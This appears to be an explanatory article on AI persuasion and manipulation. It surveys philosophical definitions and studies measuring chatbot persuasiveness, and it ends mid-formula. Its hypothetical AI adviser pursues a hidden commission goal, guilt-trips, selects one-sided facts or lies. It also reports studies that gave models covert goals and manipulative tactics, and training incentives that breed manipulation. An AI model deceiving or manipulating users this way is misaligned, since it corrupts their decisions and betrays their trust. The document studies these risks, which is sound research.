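# Persuasion and manipulation by AI systems: when attempts to change a person's mind become unsafe

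## What are the ways an AI can influence a person?

Influence is any way of changing what a person believes, wants or does. People influence one another through argument, advice, advertising, flattery, bribes and threats, and philosophers and lawyers have long tried to determine which methods are acceptable. Conversational software now influences people in some of the same ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier. Much of the resulting influence is harmless or welcome. People who sign up for an AI weight-loss or study coach, for example, are asking to be persuaded. It is hard to distinguish such help from influence that wrongs or harms the person.

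### The system and the people behind it

A conversational AI, or chatbot, replies to messages in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a program that developers train in two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict how text continues. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by giving it examples of good answers to copy, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on which answers people prefer. The finished product adds a chat window, filters, web access and other parts to the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built around GPT-5 and several other models.

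A conversation with an AI system involves a developer that trains the model, a deployer that puts it to use in a product, and a user who talks to it. Anthropic distinguishes the same three roles in the "constitution" it wrote for its Claude models: the company itself, the "operators" who build on its technology, and the end users. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a shop might run its customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

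Deployers steer a model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. Most of these instructions are routine. For example, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a line from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points and bold type if a user asks. The article also notes that Anthropic publishes such prompts while other AI companies keep theirs private. Users therefore often cannot read the instructions behind the answers they get.

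### Kinds of influence

Persuasion is communication meant to change a person's beliefs or choices, whatever method it uses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation.

Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person can examine and reject. It succeeds only if the person finds the case convincing after examining it.

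Manipulation gets around or corrupts a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about exactly where it begins, but everyday cases are easy to recognise. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might then make her feel guilty, exploit one of her fears, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his.

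Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, whether by a lie or by a true statement chosen to mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Much manipulation needs no falsehood, since a guilt trip, for example, can work on someone who has every fact right.

Nudging changes how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. A surgeon who tells patients that 90% of people survive an operation may get more of them to agree to it than one who says that 10% die, although the two figures mean the same thing. A cafeteria manager can put the healthier food at eye level. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the term, meant changes that help people choose better, but a seller can use the same techniques for profit. People disagree about whether nudges count as manipulation.

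Incentive-based influence attaches rewards or penalties to the options themselves, as an employer's bonus or a fine does. Coercion is the extreme case, a threat that leaves the person no acceptable alternative. *Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts an armed robber with a travel salesman, both of whom make a conditional proposal. Someone who refuses the salesman is no worse off than before, but someone who refuses the robber gets hurt. Under the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's two-part test for coercion, the threat must make the person worse off than she ought to be and leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. A trivial threat fails the second part even when it is wrongful.

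Real conversations mix these methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. So it is often more useful to identify the methods in a conversation than to give the whole conversation one label.

### Maria's choice

Suppose that Maria asks an AI adviser to help her choose between two funds. She judges by expected gain, which is the average of the possible results after weighting each by its probability. The steady fund gains £50 for certain. The risky fund has a 30% chance of gaining £300 and a 70% chance of losing £100, so its expected gain is:

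0.3 × £300 − 0.7 × £100 = £90 − £70 = £20

Maria should take the steady fund, which is £30 better by her own standard. But the investment company that provides the adviser earns a commission on the risky fund. Each kind of influence could move her towards the risky fund.

| Kind of influence | What the adviser could do |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Show her sound new evidence that the chance of a gain is well above 30% |
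| Manipulation | Play on her fear of being the only one of her friends to miss out |
| Deception | Overstate the chance of a gain |
| Nudging | List the risky fund first and tick its box in advance |
| Incentive-based influence | Offer her a bonus of more than £30 for choosing the risky fund |
| Coercion | Threaten to lock her out of all her savings unless she chooses the risky fund |

The methods affect Maria's calculation in different ways. Evidence and lies both change the probabilities she uses, and she can't tell an honest forecast from a false one unless she can check them. A bonus or a threat changes the payoffs but not her forecast. The appeal to fear and the ticked box work to the extent that she stops calculating, since they change neither the probabilities nor the payoffs.

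A hidden goal is an aim that an AI pursues in a conversation without telling the person. The adviser has one if it promotes the risky fund to earn the commission and does not tell Maria why. A hidden goal can accompany any method in the table. For example, the adviser may give Maria accurate evidence but leave out the facts that favour the steady fund.

An attempt to influence someone can do two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the method itself, whether or not the attempt succeeds, while outcome harm comes from the resulting belief or action. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, but does outcome harm only when it works and leaves the person worse off. If the adviser lies, Maria buys the risky fund, and the fund gains £300,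 she ends up £250 richer than she would have been with the steady fund, but the adviser has still wronged her. Honest persuasion can do outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who is convinced, for good reasons, that they should give a child a nutritious meal, and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

### Two routes to harmful ends

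An AI's influence can become harmful because someone instructs the system to misuse it. Maria's investment company could write a system prompt that tells the adviser to favour the risky fund. Users can give such instructions too, usually to target someone else. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminals who use AI-generated messages to talk victims into sending money or revealing sensitive information.

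Training can produce similar behaviour without any such instruction. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) describes a system as having an incentive to behave in some way when that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. If a recommender system is rewarded for the time people spend watching videos, it may do best by drawing them into a long series, because people dislike abandoning something they have already spent hours on. Maria's adviser could develop in the same way if the company kept training it with commissions as the reward. Answers that stirred up her fear of missing out would sell more of the risky fund, so training would make such answers more common, even though nobody at the company had asked for them.

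Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with an incentive to manipulate people may not learn to do so, because it may have too little data or training. Language models can also learn to manipulate without being rewarded for it, by imitating internet text in which people manipulate one another. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

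Early chatbots influenced people without any plan to do so. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who was checking the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language, became convinced during his conversations with it that the model was sentient. Google had not intended this. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses the case to argue that a definition of AI persuasion should not require intent, and defines it as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users.

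The routes leave different evidence for anyone looking for the cause of a harmful conversation. An investigator with access to the system prompt can read what the deployer asked for, but a habit that came from training isn't written in any instruction, so the evidence for it has to come largely from the model's behaviour.

### How experiments measure influence

People who agree more with a policy after talking to a chatbot may have changed their answers because they had time to think or were asked the question twice. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers randomly assign some participants to talk to it and others to a control group that does something else. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the chatbot if it is larger than chance would produce.

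Many studies ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 at the start and end of the experiment. The persuasive effect is the average change in the AI group minus the average change in the control group, in percentage points. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who talk to the AI and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides, because everyone may have moved by nine points, or one person in ten by ninety.

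Two results in percentage points are not necessarily comparable, because one may measure opinions and the other mistakes. For example, a table of experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a 12-point shift in agreement on policy issues and a 40-point rise in the rate of errors people made on a task.

For outcomes that either happen or do not, such as signing a petition, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people for whom it happened divided by the number for whom it did not. If 40 of 100 people in the AI group sign, the odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. If 25 of 100 sign in the control group, the odds are 25/75, or about 0.33. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.0. The AI group had only 1.6 times as many signers, though an odds ratio of 2.0 is easy to misread as twice as many. A ratio of 1.0 means no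 difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1.0 means the event was less likely with the AI. Studies usually also give a range of uncertainty around the ratio. If that range includes 1.0, the data are compatible with no effect.

Akbulut and colleagues used these methods in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One task closely resembles Maria's choice. British participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a riskier one, discussed the decision with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, and then divided the money again. The researchers gave the model a covert goal of promoting one of the funds. For some participants they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and for others they told it not to deceive or invent information. The study counted a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint to the side the model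 or the cards favoured.

The control group in this study also received one-sided material, because the cards favoured one fund over the other. The odds ratios therefore measure the effect of a conversation with the model relative to that of slanted text. The AI's effect compared with no persuasion at all could well be larger. In a parallel task about food supplements, the model without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards.

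Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, which they measured as the share of its replies containing at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Efficacy is how much an interaction with the model changes a person's beliefs or behaviour. A single score would obscure the difference between a model that uses these tactics constantly but changes few minds and one that changes many minds with accurate facts.

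Rating something on a scale commits a person to nothing, so the researchers also tested whether people would act. Participants could sign a petition, ask to see a financial adviser, or put part of a small bonus into the strategy they had chosen. The funds, like the supplements in the health task, were fictitious, and the researchers told everyone so at the end. Researchers cannot ethically talk people into losing their real savings, so experiments of this kind measure outcome harm only through small, safe substitutes.

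## Where does persuasion become manipulation?

Researchers must decide what manipulation is before they can count the manipulative replies in a chatbot's transcripts. Most people would agree that a guilt trip is manipulative and a sound argument is not. Much of what an AI adviser might plausibly do lies between those two, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition for classifying these cases.

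Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when and why it is wrong. The answers constrain each other. If manipulation is defined as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then it is always wrong to influence someone except by argument or force, which few people would accept.

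Maria's choice between two funds can serve as a test. The steady fund gains £50 for certain and the risky fund has an expected gain of £20. Imagine four different advisers:

- The open advocate tells Maria that the company earns a commission on the risky fund, then shows her sound new evidence that its chance of a gain is well above 30%.
- The guilt-tripper tells no lies, but keeps repeating that anyone who settles for £50 is letting her family down. It makes no secret of wanting her to feel guilty.
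- The one-sided adviser gives her only true facts, all of them in favour of the risky fund, and doesn't mention the commission.
- The kind liar earns no commission. Maria is about to buy the risky fund on impulse, so it exaggerates the chance of a loss, and she takes the steady fund, which is better by her own standard.

### Bypassing reason

People often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that got someone to go out and buy a Coke without playing any part in their deliberation. Subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well, but if it did, nearly everyone would call it manipulation.

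Taken literally, though, the definition covers very little. The everyday tactics Irving might try on Tonya, such as nagging or a guilt trip, don't take away her ability to think. She knows she is giving in and may have thought about it for days.

A looser version of the definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, covers too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview gives almost no evidence about what he is like on an ordinary day, but neither seems manipulative. A defender can reply that emotions are often part of good reasoning, and that fear is a sensible response to lung cancer. Noggle grants that this may be right, but points out that it leaves open which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

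The philosopher Massimo Renzo agrees that manipulation is hostile to reason but doesn't think it has to bypass reasoning. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator relies on her reasoning to get this result. This account fits the kind liar well, because Maria reasons correctly from a false number and chooses the right fund for the wrong reason. But a person's "reasons" can mean several things, including what would in fact benefit her, what morality requires and what makes sense given her beliefs. Renzo's account is hard to apply to disputed cases until it specifies which of these it means.

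### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Because the standards also cover attention, an adviser that says only true things can still manipulate someone by making a minor fact seem like the main one.

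Philosophers who accept this approach disagree about whose standards count. A salesman who sincerely believes an inflated forecast is not manipulating his customers if he is judged by his own standards, but he may be if the standards are objective. The choice matters for language models because it is often unclear what, if anything, they believe.

Nagging is hard to explain as trickery. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent who finally buys it may have acquired no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Cases like this have led other philosophers to describe manipulation as pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea, but takes it because refusing would be awkward. Such pressure falls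 between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion.

But plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello and lets him draw his own conclusion. Most defenders of the pressure account reply that they meant only that pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative, and that trickery is enough too. This covers more cases but doesn't explain why two such different things both count as manipulation.

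Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this account, trickery leads a person into a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads her to act against her own better judgement (akrasia). But pressure probably doesn't always work this way. A parent pressured into buying a phone might calmly decide that peace in the house is worth the price, which looks more like a calculation than a mistake.

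### Hidden influence

Out of concern about online targeting, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* for a different definition of manipulation, as hidden influence. Their shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation covertly influences a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

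The reasoning is that people who know someone is trying to steer them can take that into account. Susser and colleagues compare two groups of friends. One group openly parades martinis in front of a person who ought not to drink. They consider this temptation rather than manipulation, because the person can see what is happening and try to resist it. The other group wants the person to stay sober and quietly posts articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will come across them. They call this manipulation, even though the person ends up making a decision they would endorse.

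An open guilt trip is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, because he knows how guilty she will feel, and she cancels. Klenk adds an online case in which Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they are appearing but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

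Susser and colleagues reply to such cases with a dilemma. Either Janice could not resist her father's pressure and he coerced her, or she could have resisted and bad reasons persuaded her. Neither description fits well. Janice had a reasonable alternative, going to New York, so her father's conduct falls short of coercion. Saying that he merely persuaded her puts a weekend of emotional pressure in the same category as an honest argument.

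Klenk also raises an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think of her in this model. If manipulation must stay hidden, whether he manipulated her depends on how alert she was. That moves the burden from the manipulator to the target, and suggests that we could abolish manipulation by teaching people to spot it. Defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would avoid the problem, but Susser and colleagues insist that a trick the target has seen through is only an attempt. They can defend this to some extent, since an attempted theft isn't a theft either and may deserve just as much blame. This defence doesn't help with Janice, whose father never tried to hide anything.

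### Carelessness about reasons

Under Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown the target no reason at all. Janice's father fits this definition, as do the advertisers who target Zaire.

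The definition suggests a practical test for, say, a meditation app that reminds its users to be mindful. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show people why a pause would do them good, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renamed the idea from "carelessness" to "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan carefully.

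The obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it counts far too much as manipulation. Most sellers do not aim to show buyers the reasons they have, and parents often can't do this with small children. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not bad by definition, so each case needs a separate moral judgement. This is consistent, but people ordinarily call something manipulation partly to warn others about it, and the word loses that use under Klenk's definition.

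A harder case comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician uses sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win the election, and she would use slogans if those worked better. In Klenk's view she is still acting manipulatively, yet her voters hear the same arguments a sincere candidate would have given and can evaluate them just as well. Klenk's account is therefore a better guide to the persuader than to the effect on the audience. It is still useful because it directs attention to whether a persuader, human or artificial, would keep using good arguments if they stopped working.

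### Definitions that admit degrees

In 2016, Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped introduce nudges, defined an action as manipulative to the extent that it "fails to sufficiently engage" someone's ability to reflect and deliberate (as quoted by Klenk). By this definition, manipulation comes in degrees, which suits real conversations.

The interview candidate in his best suit is also a problem for Sunstein's definition, because he isn't asking anyone to reflect on the suit. The word "sufficiently" in the definition allows for a reply, because a first impression calls for little deliberation and a decision about savings calls for a lot. Klenk objects that this reply relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence, since one would already have to know how much reflection each situation calls for.

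In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition could capture the everyday idea of manipulation. He proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that this right needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms governments should regulate. His position is reasonable for a legislator, who can name particular practices, but less useful to someone judging a conversation that no legislator foresaw.

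Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks the search for a definition is mistaken in principle. In his view, manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and operating a person like a mechanism. A case can have more or fewer of these features, and no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts as manipulation the small manoeuvres that ease social awkwardness. His view explains why the argument over definitions has gone on so long, but developers can't use it to decide where to stop.

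### Frameworks for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine these into a single definition, partly because each is hard to measure.

Analysts can use causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's actions affect its reward, to check whether training gives the system an incentive to manipulate people. But it is often unclear what the diagram should include or how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. An incentive is also neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and an untrained system producing random outputs could, by a very unlikely chance, behave manipulatively without one.

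Intent here means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Checking this usually requires knowing what the system is pursuing and what it expects to happen, and a language model has no readable record of either. But a definition without intent could also cover a system that tries random actions during training and happens to do something covert and harmful. It seems wrong to call that accident manipulation.

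Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking people is a poor way to measure it, because they may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say that a chatbot tried to change their mind. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably required for manipulation. In their view, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. This is close to the dilemma that Susser and colleagues put to Janice, and it has the same weakness.

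Judging whether a system's influence has harmed someone requires a baseline. The simplest is the person as she was before, but then every change is suspect, including learning the news. A better baseline is how she would have changed without the system. For a video recommender, though, "without the system" could mean random videos, the newest videos, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Someone must also decide which changes are bad, which is a political question if the system moves people to the left or right. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help children learn.

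El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by what a system produces, without referring to any state of mind in the machine. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, wants or does, if it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on process harm, partly because outcome harm varies so much from person to person. An AI that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. The developer can't foresee which user the AI will talk to, but can recognise gaslighting (making people doubt their own grip on reality) whoever the target is. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore rank deception and manipulative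 strategies, including appeals to guilt, as the riskiest mechanisms. They rank personalisation lowest because fitting a sound argument to someone's concerns doesn't damage that person's reasoning, although it can make other tactics more effective.

They also hold that there is wide consensus against process harms, which is plausible for gaslighting but less so for cases where the definitions conflict. The nature of the harm is also disputed. El-Sayed and colleagues say it consists of damage to a person's autonomy or cognitive integrity, but Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether a technology reduces autonomy. If they are right, process harm needs another basis in some cases. One candidate is the philosopher Claudia Mills's 1995 idea that a manipulator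 uses reasons as tools for moving a person, so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Treating someone that way can be wrong even if they remain autonomous.

### The verdicts on four conversations

The table applies each account to Maria's four advisers and gives a verdict on whether the adviser manipulates her.

| Account | Open advocate | Guilt-tripper | One-sided adviser | Kind liar |
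|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Interfering with reasoning (Renzo) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes, unless she could easily discover the commission | Yes |
| Carelessness about reasons | Depends on why it chose the evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
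| Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2016) | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Four axes | No | No | Probably | Probably, though she gains |
| Manipulative outputs (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On almost every account, the open advocate is not manipulating Maria. The exception is Klenk's account, on which the adviser resembles Gorin's politician if it shows her good evidence only because good evidence is persuasive.

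The accounts differ most over the guilt-tripper. Under those that require manipulation to be covert, it isn't manipulating Maria, because she can see what it is doing. The other accounts are based on how the pressure affects her choice, and seeing the pressure doesn't remove it. These accounts are more convincing, because if openness were enough, a company could make almost any emotional pressure acceptable by announcing it in advance.

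The one-sided adviser says nothing false, so it is less obvious what is wrong with its conduct. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about recent crashes, all of which happened. In Maria's case, the undisclosed commission makes the true facts weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose there are many relevant facts, half favouring each fund. An impartial adviser who picked ten at random would pick ten in favour of the risky fund only about once in 1,024 attempts (½ to the power of ten). An adviser that selects favourable facts does so every time. If Maria takes the adviser to be impartial, ten out of ten looks like powerful evidence that the risky fund is better, but if she knew about the commission, she could conclude only that ten such facts exist.

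Disclosure would therefore solve only part of the problem. The adviser would no longer count as manipulating Maria on the hidden-influence account, but still would on Klenk's, because the adviser would still be choosing facts to make a sale. Maria would also still lack the facts about the steady fund, even if she knew that the adviser had left something out.

The kind liar does not manipulate Maria under the pressure account, because lying puts no pressure on her. Defenders of the account would call the lie trickery instead. It is harder to say whether the lie was wrong, given that it left her with the better fund. Noggle tests the view that manipulation is always wrong with an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Hardly anyone would condemn the interrogator. A more moderate view is that manipulation always counts against an action but that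 other considerations can outweigh it. In another of Noggle's examples, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. He may have acted rightly overall, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her.

According to Renzo, manipulation that serves the target's own goals is still wrong because the manipulator makes her success his project and does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The kind liar also had no emergency to excuse it, as the interrogator did, and it could have shown Maria her own figures, £50 against £20.

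### Manipulation without human intentions

Several of these definitions assume that the manipulator intends to manipulate. But if Maria's adviser learned to exploit her fears because it was trained to earn commissions, nobody would have chosen that tactic.

People can manipulate others without a fully formed plan. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for manipulators to aim at getting their way and be reckless about how they do it, and that they need not be aware of this aim. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Young children can also be manipulative long before they could describe a strategy.

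Philosophers disagree about whether software can manipulate people. Some say manipulation doesn't require intent. Others say it does, and conclude that software can't manipulate, or does so only in a looser sense. One can also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people.

Carroll and colleagues redefine intent so that it can apply to software without implying a human-like mind. They review a proposal by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner that, roughly, counts an action as intended if the system performed it, could have done something else, and expected it to serve the system's goals at least as well as any alternative. They also discuss testing for intent by changing the situation and observing how the system responds. If an adviser switches to flattery when guilt stops working on Maria, and keeps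 switching to whatever sells the fund, its behaviour looks planned. Its behaviour looks less planned if it produces the same guilt-inducing sentence whatever she says.

Klenk judges manipulation by a system's function instead of by intention. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, whether or not any employee intended that. YouTube's "watch next" feature selects videos to keep people watching, regardless of whether it shows them a reason to watch. On this view, such systems can manipulate without intending anything.

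Klenk's account of manipulation risks classifying every AI system as manipulative. In 2022 he suggested that machines might face an obstacle in principle to influencing people without manipulating them, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons. He based this on a 2018 book, which predates today's conversational systems. Taken at face value, the suggestion means that a system that argues openly is manipulative, along with one that guilt-trips people, simply because both are software. By 2024 Klenk described avoiding such an overly broad classification as a key challenge for his account.

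Blame depends on what people intended or neglected, and Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility. But to decide whether Maria needs protection, we have to look at how the adviser affects her reasoning. Undeserved guilt distorts her choice in the same way whether a salesman planned it or a training process happened to reward it. A definition based on outputs, like that of El-Sayed and colleagues, is therefore more useful for judging a conversation. Evidence of planning is still useful, because a system that adapts its tactics is likely to find a way around a ban on any one of them.

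### True claims too fast to examine

Rational persuasion depends on a person being able to examine the reasons, but a chatbot can make claims faster than anyone can check them. Even if every claim is true and relevant, there may be too many to examine. Researchers can measure this using claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation.

El-Sayed and colleagues say in a note to their definitions that arguing with people in a language they don't speak, or in technical terms they can't follow, is not rational persuasion and is closer to manipulation disguised as such. On this view, even good reasons don't count as rational persuasion if the audience can't use them. The same reasoning extends to speed. If Maria gets forty claims about the risky fund in two minutes, she may understand every sentence but have time to evaluate only a few.

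However, presenting a large number of claims or arguments may not be manipulative in itself. A long textbook contains more claims than its readers will ever check, but nobody calls it manipulative. People constantly rely on sources they have good grounds to trust. Noggle describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that he does not want them. This is excessive, but it does not seem to be manipulation.

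The textbook's readers, however, can stop, reread a page and look for a rival book. Maria could do the same if the adviser let her set the pace, told her which three points mattered most and gave her the strongest facts on the other side. She could then consult its many claims as she would a textbook. Without those options she has little to go on except the number of claims, which is a poor guide if the adviser has selected them. An impartial adviser choosing at random from an evenly divided body of facts would produce forty facts in a row favouring the risky fund about once in a trillion attempts. A selective adviser can do so in every conversation, and each true claim it adds further misleads someone who believes it is impartial.

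The accounts disagree about such a flood much as they do about the one-sided adviser. It is trickery if it leads Maria to treat quantity as proof. It is hidden influence if she could not easily tell that the volume of claims, rather than their content, was moving her. On Klenk's account, the question is whether there are forty claims because each shows her something she needs to know or because forty work better than four. Even if the claims are true and the flood is not manipulation on any of these accounts, it is rational persuasion only if she has a real opportunity to examine the claims and say no.

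## How persuasive are AI systems, and why?

In recent experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI system moved people's average agreement with a political statement by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. In writing, the best systems now persuade strangers better than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. Much of that lead seems to come from the AI making far more factual claims in a conversation than a person has time to type.

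### How far a conversation moves opinions

Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, led or co-led three of the main studies. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 percentage points across all the versions tested, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that a system with every feature set for maximum persuasion would reach 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who disagreed.

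Part of AI's persuasive effect comes from conversation. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its sample was much smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

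Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, since most already know whom they prefer. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, from the science news service Scimex, the US sample was 2,306 people and the model had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, and AIhub,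 a website about AI research, reports that opposition voters in many cases moved ten points or more.

These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release on the study (Nature Asia, 2025). Telling people about an attempt to persuade them evidently doesn't prevent it from working, which is a problem for the view that disclosure makes influence acceptable.

### AI against human experts

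Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 participants who were not persuaders did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. Those in the control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders came from several groups:

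- Ordinary people recruited through a survey website.
- The winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- Debaters who had competed at world championship level. They chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for about an hour and a half with real participants, and could win £1,000.
- Canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

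The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, they moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group, about 6 points more than the debaters did. In the third, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved them 5.9 points further. No individual layperson or debater was more persuasive than the AI. The human persuaders' choice of style does not explain the gap. In most of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

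The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the length of the debaters' own.

Slowing the replies was easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target every day, using the formula

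target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

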